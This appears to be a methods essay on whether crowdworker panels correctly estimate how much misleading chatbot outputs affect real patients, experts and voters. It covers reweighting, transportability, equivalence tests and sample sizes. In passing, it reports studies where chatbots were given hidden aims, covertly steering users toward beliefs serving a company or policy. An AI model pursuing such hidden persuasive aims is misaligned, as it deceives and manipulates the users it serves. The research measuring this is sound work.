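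Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots. Their conclusion is convincing for arguments that a company slips into conversations about other subjects. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably increased their exposure, so ordinary users might have seen even fewer of these arguments. But the experiment tested a deliberately restrained instruction on one policy, and a company that accepted a greater risk of detection could probably have a larger effect.

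The conclusion does not apply to a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain. The patient has chosen the subject and wants the answer, so a misleading reply will always reach them. In this way, medical use is more like the arranged conversation than the covert one. The experiment also measured support for a policy, which is neither true nor false, so it shows how much people's opinions changed but not whether anyone was misled.

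In the Prolific study in the table's last row, one open conversation about basic income moved 1,000 crowdworkers by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, 1.6 or 2.3 times the effect on the voters. The comparison is rough because the voters had answered questions about basic income repeatedly over the summer, which may have made their answers more stable, and because both estimates for crowdworkers have wide margins of error. Crowdworkers may not be more persuadable than voters, but the size of an effect on a panel clearly depends on more than the technology.

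### How long a false belief lasts

In an earlier test on the same users, the chatbot's effect on attitudes faded after the conversations ended. For about a week in July, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference between the groups was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 in the surveys five to eight weeks after the first, and 0.03 at the end of September, when it was no longer statistically significant.

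The effect on a factual belief faded more slowly. Users who had heard the one-sided case were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and about 0.10 eight weeks later. This was one of five questions in a test the researchers had not preregistered, so the result may be due to chance. But if effects on factual beliefs last longer than effects on opinions, studies of political attitudes may exaggerate how quickly the damage from a misleading output wears off. Velez and colleagues had planned to question everyone again four weeks after the main experiment but cancelled this because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the open conversation's larger effect would have lasted.

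The right time to measure a belief depends on when people will act on it. Someone with a sudden headache decides within the hour, so it is appropriate to question a panel straight after it sees the output. A person with diabetes may act for years on what a chatbot said about diet, and during that time will see doctors, read other advice and get blood test results. A panel's immediate answers could therefore greatly overstate the lasting effect. They could also understate it if the patient asks the same chatbot every month and keeps getting the same wrong answer.

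### Whether people act on what they say

A lasting belief matters most when it changes what someone does, but panel studies usually measure beliefs and intentions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British crowdworkers from Prolific, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

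The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

There are too few versions to rule out a real connection. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.78 for the second. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes in the second experiment, yet it produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points). A strategy that combined all the others produced the largest (23.7 points).

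Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. Supporters can't become much more favourable, but they may still need prompting to act. Similarly, the chatbot's reassurance raises belief by only six points in the patient with a history of migraines, but that is enough to keep them at home. Measuring only the change in belief would make the output seem less harmful to this patient than to the role-player, who still goes to hospital.

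Signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to more serious behaviour such as vaccination. They also paid people to take part in the conversation, so their figures, like those from other panel studies, may depend on attention that people would not give unpaid.

Research on medical advice often measures only what people intend to do. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people from an online recruitment platform 15 chatbot replies about problems such as heartburn, chest pain and a child's fever. They classified five of the replies as inaccurate but did not have a clinician check the classification. On average, 23% of participants agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate, from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. Participants also said whether they would follow the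 advice or seek a second opinion, but the researchers stress that these were intentions in imaginary situations. The Oxford participants' choices of care were hypothetical too. With real patients, researchers could use appointment and hospital records to see who sought care and how soon, provided that the patients consented and a clinician stepped in before a wrong answer could do harm.

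## When a finding holds for other receivers

Crowdworkers who only imagine having a headache may give a poor estimate of how many patients a chatbot misleads, yet correctly show that it can mislead some. Before applying a panel's result to target users, researchers therefore have to decide which of four claims they are making: that an output misleads someone, that it moves people away from the truth on average, that one model misleads more than another, or that the effect has a particular size.

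A developer searching for dangerous answers before a release may only need to know that an answer can mislead someone. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs to know which one misleads more. To decide whether either is worth having, it also needs to know how much each one misleads.

The direction of an effect can hold for other receivers even when its size does not. If a fifth of a panel clicks at random, every effect shrinks by a fifth, but its direction and the ranking of the models stay the same. In the research on universal basic income, an open conversation moved both Prolific workers and voters towards the chatbot's view, but it moved the workers roughly twice as far.

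Averages can also hide harm. If an output raises belief in a false claim by 15 points in half its receivers and lowers it by 15 points in the other half, the average change is zero, even though the output misled half of them.

### Reweighting the panel

When a panel contains the same kinds of people as the target users but in different proportions, researchers can correct for the difference. They estimate the effect in each subgroup of the panel, then average those effects using the target users' proportions:

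effect among target users = sum over subgroups of (effect in the subgroup × the subgroup's share of the target users)

Suppose model A raises acceptance of false claims by 30 percentage points among novices and 10 points among experienced readers, while model B raises it by 20 points in both groups. Novices make up 40% of the panel but 90% of the target users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
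| Effect on novices | 30 points | 20 points |
| Effect on experienced readers | 10 points | 20 points |
| Average in the panel (40% novices) | 18 points | 20 points |
| Average among target users (90% novices) | 28 points | 20 points |

Model A's average is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 points in the panel and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 points among the target users. A company that chose A because it did better on the panel would pick the model that misleads its customers more. If n is the share of novices, A's average is 10 + 20n, so A is the worse model whenever novices are the majority.

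The direction of an effect can reverse in the same way. An output that misleads novices by 15 points and corrects experienced readers by 15 would score −3 points on this panel, which looks like a small benefit, but +12 points among the target users, which is a net harm.

Some patterns are safe whatever the proportions, provided that each subgroup responds the same way in both populations.

| Claim | When it holds for any mix of the subgroups |
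|---|---|
| The output misleads someone | It misleads some people in every subgroup |
| It misleads people on average | Its average effect is harmful in every subgroup |
| Model A misleads more than model B | A misleads more than B in every subgroup |
| The effect has a certain size | The effect is the same size in every subgroup |

With two subgroups, the error from ignoring the mix is the difference in one subgroup's share between the panel and the target users, multiplied by the difference in effect between the subgroups. For model A this is (0.9 − 0.4) × (30 − 10) = 10 points. If the effects for novices and experienced readers had differed by only 2 points, the same mismatch would have changed the average by 1 point. A panel can therefore differ greatly from the target users and still give nearly the right answer, if the traits on which it differs hardly affect the result.

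Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a panel of 1,000, each of the 400 novices would count 2.25 times and each experienced reader about 0.17 times. If answers vary equally in both groups, the reweighted result is about as precise as one from 490 people drawn directly from the target users. If the panel had only 50 novices, the result would be about as precise as one from 62 such people.

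### Conditions for transfer

Reweighting works if researchers have measured every moderator that is more common in one population than in the other, the panel includes every kind of target user, and the task and outcome mean the same thing in the study as in real use.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, put this kind of reasoning on a formal footing. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, then

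P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

In a study of misleading output, x is what the researchers show, y is the resulting belief, and z is the subgroup. The notation do(x) means that the researchers assigned the output instead of letting people choose it, and an asterisk marks the target users. Subtracting this formula for the control condition from the same formula for the output gives the reweighting formula.

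To state the conditions formally, let

- τ(z) be the average effect on panel members in subgroup z
- τ\*(z) be the average effect on target users in subgroup z if they took part in the same study
- ω\*(z) be the average effect on those target users in real use

Then the panel gives the right answer for real use if

- τ(z) = τ\*(z) for every subgroup, which holds when z includes all the moderators that differ between the populations
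- P(z) > 0 wherever P\*(z) > 0, so that no kind of target user is missing from the panel
- τ\*(z) = ω\*(z), so that taking part in a study does not itself change the effect

These conditions are sufficient, but a lucky combination of errors can also produce the right average.

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect *transportable* if researchers can calculate a single value for it from experiments in one population and observations of the other, whatever the unknown details of the causes. To check this, researchers draw a diagram of the causes and add an arrow pointing to each part of the process that may differ between the populations. The Los Angeles formula works if an arrow points to age, but not if one points to the outcome, because then people of the same age might respond differently in New York.

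The paper covers natural differences between populations and leaves selection into a sample to related work. Crowdworkers choose to sign up, so applying the formula to them also assumes that they respond like people with the same measured traits who don't sign up.

### Traits that stand in for other traits

Researchers often measure something convenient in place of the trait that matters. In another example by Pearl and Bareinboim, age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have recorded only language skills, which vary with age and don't themselves affect the response. Suppose New Yorkers have better language skills.

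If New Yorkers have better language skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs correcting. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn sooner, the original result is right, and reweighting it by language skill would make it wrong. Data on language skills, treatment and outcome cannot distinguish the two cases, so choosing between them requires knowing why the cities differ.

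Researchers could go wrong in this way if they used education as a proxy for medical knowledge. Suppose an output about a drug raises false belief by 5 points among people who know the drug and by 30 among people who don't. In the panel, half the graduates and a tenth of the non-graduates know it, so the effect is 17.5 points for graduates and 27.5 for non-graduates. Among the hospital's patients, a nurse has explained the drug to 80% of both groups, so the effect is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. Reweighting the panel by education can only give a figure between 17.5 and 27.5 points, which is too high for these patients.

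Researchers should measure traits such as trust in the chatbot before showing the output, as with attention checks, because the output can change them. If they measure trust afterward, comparing it with the target users' ordinary level of trust would give the wrong weights.

### How the conditions fail for patients and experts

A study of patients can easily miss a moderator. Researchers can ask panel members how much they usually worry about their health, but the answers are a poor guide to the fear of someone who has just found a lump. They can also ask doctors on a panel for their speciality and years of practice, but two cardiologists with the same answers may still differ in how readily they overrule a machine. Cardiologists who take paid surveys may not be typical in this respect.

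The panel may include nobody from some other groups of target users. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's chatbot users have just received a diagnosis, and nobody on the panel has. The output raises acceptance of a false claim by 15 percentage points among people like the other four-fifths, who therefore contribute 12 points to the average. In principle, the effect on the missing fifth could be anything from −100 to 100 points, so the overall effect could be anywhere from −8 to 32 points, and even its direction is uncertain. If researchers assume that the output misleads newly diagnosed people by between 0 and 50 points on average, the range narrows to 12 to 22 points. That range depends on the assumption, and recruiting more panel members of the same kind would not narrow it.

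An expert panel can have the same gap. If it includes pharmacists from high-street shops but none from cancer wards, reweighting the answers can't show how a cancer pharmacist would respond to a wrong dose. Statistical software may still produce an estimate by extending a trend from the pharmacists on the panel, but that estimate relies on the trend holding for cancer pharmacists too.

The task can differ even when the people match. For example, a real patient might read a vignette about someone else's chest pain, or a doctor might judge written cases with no patient to examine. In the notation above, τ(z) may equal τ\*(z) in both studies while ω\*(z) is quite different.

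Outcomes can differ in the same way. Reweighting a panel's immediate slider ratings cannot show whether patients will skip their tablets the following month.

### Why more participants do not fix a different setting

Researchers can reweight only for things that vary within their data. They can compare panel members who have a chronic illness with those who don't, but if every member is at home imagining an illness, no comparison within the panel shows what a real one would change. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong study this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026), using Egami and Hartman's distinction between differences in the people and differences in the context.

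Their main example uses experiments with small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans on household revenue in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. The researchers use nine terms to describe how the countries differ in interest rates, loan sizes and loan promotion. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine terms remain unknown. Adding borrowers in the same countries makes each country's result more precise but does not add a comparison.

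The same reasoning applies to a medical chatbot. Suppose researchers have two studies of the same misleading answer. In the first, people imagine having the symptoms and get three minutes to check the answer, which raises false belief by 20 points. In the second, people actually have the symptoms and get several days to check, and false belief rises by 8 points. The researchers want to know how the answer affects people who have the symptoms and must decide within minutes.

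Let a be the change in the effect from having real symptoms and b the change from having more time. If the two changes simply add up, the studies show that a + b = −12. The researchers want to know 20 + a, but the studies do not determine a on its own. Real symptoms might reduce the effect by 12 points while more time does nothing, or the reverse.

To make progress, the researchers have to limit how large each change can be.

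| Largest change allowed from either feature | Possible effect on people with real symptoms and little time |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 14 points |
| 10 points | 10 to 18 points |
| 15 points | 5 to 23 points |
| No limit | Unknown |

A limit below 6 points would contradict the two studies, because the changes have to add up to −12. With a limit of 15, the researchers would not know whether having real symptoms makes people easier or harder to mislead. Repeating both studies with ten times as many people would make the 20 and the 8 more precise but leave the rest of the table unchanged. A third study of people who had real symptoms and little time would answer the question directly.

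Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range, so readers can see which conclusions come from the data and which from the researchers' judgement. Their method still relies on the assumed form of the model, in which the effects of fear and extra time are added together. If a frightened person uses extra time quite differently from a calm one, the ranges in the table could be wrong.

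### Survey experiments that replicated

Despite these difficulties, crowdworkers' results in survey experiments on social and political attitudes have tended to resemble those from national samples. Mullinix and colleagues (2015) ran 20 experiments on both MTurk and national samples, and the effects had a correlation of 0.75. In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock (2018) repeated 12 experiments on subjects such as gun control, immigration and free trade. The original experiments had used random samples of a defined population, usually American adults. Across 40 pairs of estimates, the correlation was 0.85.

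Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on MTurk, all in the same direction as the original effects.

For three of the experiments, Coppock also recruited a fresh national sample. The original and fresh national results had a correlation of 0.85, while the MTurk results had correlations of 0.90 with the original and 0.96 with the fresh sample. The MTurk results therefore matched the national results at least as well as those matched each other, though this comparison rests on only ten effects.

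Effects on MTurk and in a national sample can be highly correlated but differ in size. The correlation would be perfect even if every effect on MTurk were exactly half as large as in the national sample. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared the sizes in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, using 27 pairs of experiments from the two earlier projects. For each of 16 subgroups, such as women, graduates and people over 60, they estimated how large the national effects were relative to those on MTurk, where 1 would mean equal sizes. The estimates ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates, though some were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for independents of 0.19 to 1.68.

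In 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), the effect on a subgroup differed significantly between the two samples. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some were probably real. However, none of the comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions.

The national and MTurk results might have agreed because people all responded in much the same way, or because their responses varied in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues checked whether the subgroups that responded most strongly in the national sample also did so on MTurk. Mostly they did not, and within each experiment the subgroups' effects clustered around the overall average. The researchers concluded that the effects varied little from person to person, so it hardly mattered who took part.

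The paper's analyses used 69,599 observations, although its abstract refers to 101,745 survey responses. According to a 2026 correction, *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, the larger figure counts some groups of respondents several times and includes people who were not assigned to the experiment in question. The correction does not change the estimates or conclusions.

Coppock's replications date from 2015. By the early 2020s MTurk had far more careless participants, so the same experiments run then would have found smaller effects. Both kinds of sample also consist of people who answer surveys. Hartman and Jessee point out in *Generalizing Experimental Results* that we therefore can't learn about people who never respond by comparing the two. A chatbot's users will include some of those people.

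The results also support some of the four claims better than others. They are strong evidence that the direction of an effect transfers and reasonable evidence that its size roughly does. Experiments with large effects on MTurk generally had large effects nationally too, so their ranking was similar. But these experiments covered very different subjects and their effects varied widely, which made them easier to rank than two versions of a chatbot that may differ by only 2 points. A panel could easily put those versions in the wrong order even if it got both sizes nearly right.

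### When adjusting for demographics does little

Reweighting by age and politics will change little if people of different ages and politics respond alike. It also cannot correct a result that differs between places for some other reason. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 studies from 65 sites in two large projects where laboratories around the world had repeated the same psychology experiments.

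For each pair of sites, the researchers used the result from one to predict the result at the other. They adjusted for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, and calculated a range in which the other site's result should fall. The actual results fell outside these ranges too often, so the sites must have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The paper cites an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' measured traits explained less than 10% of the variation between sites.

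Jin and colleagues also found that, on a common scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was often smaller than the difference in their measured traits. Researchers could therefore use the measured difference as a rough limit on the unexplained one. In the two projects, ranges calculated this way were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ranges.

That limit is probably unsafe to apply when generalizing from a panel to patients. The laboratories were trying to run the same study on broadly similar people, and their differences came from many small accidents. Jin and colleagues warn against relying on the pattern when the recruitment strategy changes, such as from students to only middle-aged people. Switching from healthy crowdworkers to patients from a cancer clinic is at least as large a change.

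### Why misleading AI outputs may be different

Most of the survey experiments tried to shift attitudes by framing an issue or giving people information about it. Almost anyone could understand the material, and few people had knowledge that would help them resist it. A false answer about a drug is different because people may differ in whether they know the fact that shows it is false.

In their replications, Coppock and colleagues compared people by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, but did not measure what they knew about each subject. They argue that because the measured traits mattered so little, large differences due to unmeasured traits are unlikely. That inference is reasonable for political attitudes but weaker for factual errors, because age and party don't reliably predict whether someone knows that St John's wort interferes with the contraceptive pill.

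Results from two samples can match less closely when a treatment affects some groups differently from others. In 2014, Krupnikov and Levine compared an MTurk sample with a YouGov sample, using treatments they expected to have such uneven effects. Coppock puts the correlation between the effects in the two samples at only 0.41.

Knowledge can matter a lot among professionals. When radiologists saw wrong AI suggestions, the very experienced were 26 points more accurate than the inexperienced. Moving from a group with 20% veterans and 80% beginners to one with 80% veterans and 20% beginners would therefore raise accuracy on those cases by about 15 points (0.6 × 26), if nothing else changed. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, age and race made no reliable difference.

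The subject of the output probably determines how well a result transfers. If a chatbot invents a story about an event that happened this morning, hardly anyone will know it is false, so crowdworkers may respond much like the public. The same could be true of a puzzle that requires care but no special knowledge. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug that its target users take every day, a panel will probably overstate the harm, unless the error is in a technical detail lay readers would not follow.

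Here too, a panel may support some of the four claims but not others. If panel members believe a wrong dose, that shows the answer can mislead people who do not know the drug. Some patients will be like them, but the result doesn't show how many. It may not even show which of two chatbots is safer for patients. If one makes obvious errors and the other makes subtle ones, patients could catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, while the panel misses both.

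### Lay raters of virtual agents

Some findings have held across populations. Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020) recruited 24 people to a laboratory in Stockholm, 24 from Prolific and 24 from MTurk for *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* Everyone watched pairs of ten-second videos of a computer-generated character gesturing while speaking, and chose the video with the more human-like movements. Two AI models had generated the gestures, so the study measured which model people preferred.

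The three groups' preferences did not differ significantly, and people agreed with one another to a similar extent in each group, even though the MTurk workers were quite different from the others in age and education. They averaged 41 years of age, compared with 28 in both other groups, and 58% had a degree, compared with 96%.

The study came close to meeting the conditions for transfer. All three groups saw the same kinds of videos and answered the same question, and judging whether a gesture looks human takes no specialist knowledge. Such characters are meant for ordinary viewers, whom crowdworkers can represent fairly well.

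Higher pay may have helped. The online workers earned about $28 an hour, and all of them passed every check that told them to report a video as broken. In an earlier study that paid about $9 an hour, more than three-quarters of the MTurk workers ran out of time or failed too many checks. The earlier checks were also harder to recognise because they used damaged videos instead of explicit instructions, so pay may not be the only reason for the improvement.

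The finding is less precise than it sounds, because each group made only about 360 usable judgements. Even if these were all independent, a difference of about 7 percentage points between two groups' preferences might not have been statistically significant. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so the real margin is wider. If one model had been only slightly better than the other, the study could not have shown that all three groups would rank them the same way.

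The study also measured preferences, which have no right answer. Jonell and colleagues suggest repeating it with professional gesture analysts. If experts noticed faults that lay viewers missed, that would mean crowdworkers cannot represent experts, but the original result would still hold for lay viewers.

### A second model on the same panel

Researchers sometimes repeat a study with a different AI model and describe the result as generalisable. This tests whether the finding depends on the model, but not whether it depends on the participants. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example.

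Researchers recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim that served a company's interests, in others it had a hidden aim meant to help the user, and in the rest it had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Those whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it was promoting.

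Shen and colleagues then repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 more people from Prolific. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the original study. The researchers take this as evidence that the result generalises across advanced models. It suggests that GPT-4o was not a special case, although with only 115 people, the true averages could differ by 3 or 4 points.

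But the two studies recruited participants from the same source. In the main sample, 72% used AI at least weekly, and everyone had signed up to take paid studies. If such people are unusually easy or hard to influence, both models' results would be off in the same direction and still agree.

The agreement is also partly due to the measure. The figures of 15.7 and 15.8 count movement in either direction, so a move from 40 to 55 and a move from 55 to 40 each count as 15 points. People who place a slider twice rarely choose exactly the same spot, and two groups of Prolific workers may be equally inconsistent whatever the chatbot tells them. The paper's standardised effects imply an average net movement of only about 3 points in each study. Many of the statements were also matters of opinion, such as whether AI can provide emotional support, so the movement does not show how far anyone was misled.

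Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. They then added the participant's age, education, personality, moral values and use of AI. This barely improved three models' predictions and modestly improved the fourth's. Perhaps these traits hardly affect how much people change their ratings, as in the survey experiments, or perhaps the models could not use the information. The added information did not include how much participants knew about the subject they discussed.

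To test whether a finding holds for other receivers, researchers would have to keep the chatbot and its instructions the same and change the people. For the questions about investing, they could have given GPT-4o's conversations to 115 people who were about to invest their own savings. A similar result would have been evidence about investors as well as crowdworkers.

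## Testing a panel against its target users

To find out whether a panel's result holds for patients, researchers can repeat the experiment with some patients. The *target sample* is a smaller group of actual target users who do the same task as the panel. Researchers randomly assign the members of both groups to the output or the control condition, and use the same outputs and questions throughout. They then compare the two effects:

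difference between effects = (panel after output − panel control) − (target users after output − target users control)

Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim about diet to people with diabetes. The output raises acceptance of the claim from 40% to 65% among panel members and from 45% to 58% among patients at a diabetes clinic. The effects are 25 and 13 points, so they differ by 12 points. Comparing only the people who saw the output would show a difference of only 7 points, because more of the patients already believed the claim.

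The questions also have to mean the same thing to the panel and the target users. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter for American judges, describes a court that objected to a survey question because the phrase "compensatory damages" would mean little to non-lawyers. Survey researchers usually test a questionnaire on 25 to 75 people like those they plan to survey, which here means testing it on both groups.

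Pay and time limits should also be the same for the panel and the target users. If doctors will take part only for a higher fee, researchers can offer that fee to a random part of the panel and compare that part with the doctors to see how much the people differ. Because both groups know they are in a study, this comparison does not show how patients respond outside one.

### How many target users it takes

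Let N be the number of panel members in each condition, n the number of target users in each condition, and p the share of people who accept the claim. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the effects is about

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) × (1/N + 1/n))

With 1,000 panel members and 100 patients per condition, and acceptance near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.011) = 0.145, or 14.5 points. The 12-point difference in the example could therefore be anything from −2.5 to 26.5 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of patients, so increasing the panel to 10,000 per condition would reduce the margin only to 13.9 points.

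The last column of the table gives the true difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting as statistically significant (80% power).

| Target users per condition | 95% margin | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 points | 21 points |
| 250 | 9.8 points | 14 points |
| 650 | 7.0 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 9 points |

With 100 patients per condition, a true difference of 10 points would be statistically significant only about 27% of the time.

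### Showing that two effects are close

The 12-point difference in the example is not statistically significant, since its interval includes zero. This does not show that the panel and the patients responded alike. The panel's effect was nearly twice as large, and the data are compatible with a difference of 26 points as well as with no difference.

To show that the effects on the panel and the target users are close, researchers need an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, they choose the largest difference that would not matter for the decision. Diamond and colleagues note that an election pollster may need to tell 49% from 51%, while a court usually needs to know only whether an advertisement confuses about 20% or 40% of its audience. A hospital that would withdraw its chatbot whether the effect was 15 points or 25 could choose a limit of 10 points.

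Under the usual test, which has a 5% error rate, the effects count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −10 and 10 points. With 100 patients per condition, that interval extends 12.2 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could not pass even if the two measured effects were identical. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effects are the same, it would need about 750 patients per condition. With a limit of 5 points, it would need about 3,400 people per condition in each group.

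Answering a one-sided question can take much less data. The hospital may worry only that the panel understates the danger to patients. In the example, the measured effect was 12 points smaller in patients than in the panel, so the upper limit on how much larger the patients' true effect could be is −12 + 12.2 = 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the panel does not understate the danger by 10 points, though the data are not enough to establish how far the panel overstates it.

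### Asking each person more questions

Researchers can also get more information from each patient by showing several outputs. How much this helps depends on how alike one person's answers are. Let k be the number of outputs per person and ρ the correlation between the same person's answers, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. Compared with a single answer, the variance of a person's average is

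(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

For ten outputs and a correlation of 0.2, this is 2.8 / 10 = 0.28. If each panel member also judges ten outputs, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 125 target users per condition instead of 650. Thirty outputs each would reduce the number to about 100, and adding more could not reduce it below about 85. Researchers can estimate the correlation from the panel before they approach any patients.

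Mixing the conditions is more efficient still. Each person sees the output for five randomly chosen claims and control material for the other five, so a general tendency to say yes cancels out within each person. If the panel is tested the same way, about 65 target users in total could be enough, or about 100 if the output's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. But a person who catches one false answer may distrust the rest. Comparing people's responses to the first output they saw with their responses to later ones would show whether this happened.

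Having more people judge the same ten outputs doesn't show how people would respond to other outputs. For example, if errors about insulin mislead patients but errors about food don't, a test that includes only food errors cannot reveal the difference.

### Correcting the panel's estimate

When a target sample is too small to be much use alone, researchers can combine it with the panel. They take a weighted average of the two effects, giving more weight to the target sample if it is precise or if panels tend to be wrong about such people:

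weight on the target sample = (P + G) / (P + G + T)

Here P is the squared standard error of the panel's effect, T is the squared standard error of the target sample's effect, and G is the square of the typical gap between a panel's true effect and that of its target users. In the example, P is 5 and T is 50. The combined estimate depends heavily on the typical gap.

| Typical gap | Weight on the patients | Combined estimate | 95% margin |
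|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% | 23.2 points | 5.4 points |
| 5 points | 38% | 20.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 10 points | 68% | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| 20 points | 89% | 14.3 points | 13.1 points |

The patients' data alone give an estimate of 13 points with a margin of error of 13.9 points, so the panel adds little if such panels typically differ from patients by 20 points. The figure for the typical gap has to come from earlier comparisons on similar outputs. Almost no such comparisons exist for medical chatbots, so researchers would have to assume a gap and should show the results for several possible values.

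A panel can contribute more when there are many outputs to test. Suppose a developer has 500 wrong answers and wants to know their average effect on patients. The panel judges all 500 and the patients judge a random 50. The researchers use those 50 to work out how the effect on patients varies with the effect on the panel, then predict the effect of the other 450. If r is the correlation between the two groups' effects across the answers, the variance that remains, as a share of what the patients' 50 answers would give alone, is

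(1 − r²) + r² × (50 / 500)

With a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.27, so the estimate is about as precise as if patients had judged 184 answers. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.92, equivalent to only 54 answers. This calculation assumes that enough people judge each answer to measure its effect well.

A simpler method adds the average gap on the 50 shared answers to the panel's average for all 500. If the effects vary equally in both groups and the correlation is below 0.5, the method is less precise than ignoring the panel.

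### Where to find target users

Platforms such as Prolific let researchers invite only people whose profiles list a particular diagnosis, occupation or student status. This is quick, and participants filled in their profiles before they knew about the study. But the platform mostly doesn't verify their answers, and the people it finds are still crowdworkers. Comparing panelists who have diabetes with the rest of the panel can show whether having diabetes affects responses, but not whether patients who never take paid surveys would respond differently.

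Researchers who ask their own screening questions should not reveal which answer qualifies. Diamond and colleagues advise asking people which brands of orange juice they buy instead of naming the brand in the lawsuit. Researchers can likewise ask people which diagnoses they have instead of naming one. Screening questions can also influence later answers. In one drug company's lawsuit, an expert asked physicians whether they prescribed certain drugs, then asked what the letters "XL" brought to mind. The court found that the first question had led them to name a drug, when they might otherwise have thought of "long acting".

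Clinics can confirm a diagnosis from their records, but recruitment is slow, as the Boston clinic that doubled its payment found. Clinics also miss people who asked a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, who may be the ones it misled most. Universities can confirm that someone is a student, but psychology undergraduates working for course credit are a poor substitute for nursing students who use an AI tutor. Students on the same course may also tell one another which answers were false, unless they all take part at once.

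Professional networks reach people with rare skills, but there may be too few of them. Charles River Associates' *Addressing Low Response Rates In Expert Surveys* (2022) describes a lawsuit over medical devices in which the plaintiffs' expert surveyed 60 wound-care nurses and 75 physicians. The expert had contacted a selected group rather than a random sample. The nurses who took part were roughly 9% of an estimated total of about 650, and the expert could not say how many physicians there were. The defendants objected to the low response. Diamond and colleagues consider a low response rate less important than whether the people who reply differ from those who don't. Busy specialists, for example, may be less willing to answer.

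The simplest version of the test would need 1,300 nurses to reliably detect a 10-point difference, but there are only 650 in the whole profession. Asking each nurse ten questions would reduce the number needed to about 250, and mixing the conditions would reduce it to between 65 and 100.

### People who pretend to qualify

Open recruitment reaches more varied target users but also attracts impostors. Bayliff, Deacon and colleagues (2026), in *Who is really participating?*, describe a British study of crisis services for young people's mental health. They first recruited through health service trusts and community organisations, which could find people with direct experience of these services. They then widened recruitment to include a broader range of people. During recruitment, they came to doubt that some participants were genuine.

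Impostors can outnumber real patients among people who apply to take part in research activities. *Challenges of 'Imposter participants' in patient and public involvement* (Saunders, Kingstone and Chew-Graham, 2025) describes a case in which a researcher advertised for people with Long Covid to join a paid online meeting about research. The team received a large number of applications and judged most of them to be false.

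NDORMS, a medical research department at the University of Oxford, cites a 2025 review in which 18 of the 23 health studies that looked for impostor participants found some, at rates from 3% to 94%. Researchers who already suspect a problem are probably more likely to look, so these rates may be higher than in health studies generally. Payment is an obvious motive, but some of the affected studies didn't pay participants. The Oxford researchers suggest that boredom, curiosity or a wish to disrupt research may also play a part.

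People who falsely claim to belong to the target group can make the panel look more representative than it is. If 30% of the "patients" in the diabetes example are healthy impostors who respond exactly as the panel does, the difference from the panel shrinks from 12 points to 8.4. Researchers running a large enough study with a 10-point limit could then wrongly conclude that the two groups are equivalent. Impostors who click at random would instead make the groups look further apart.

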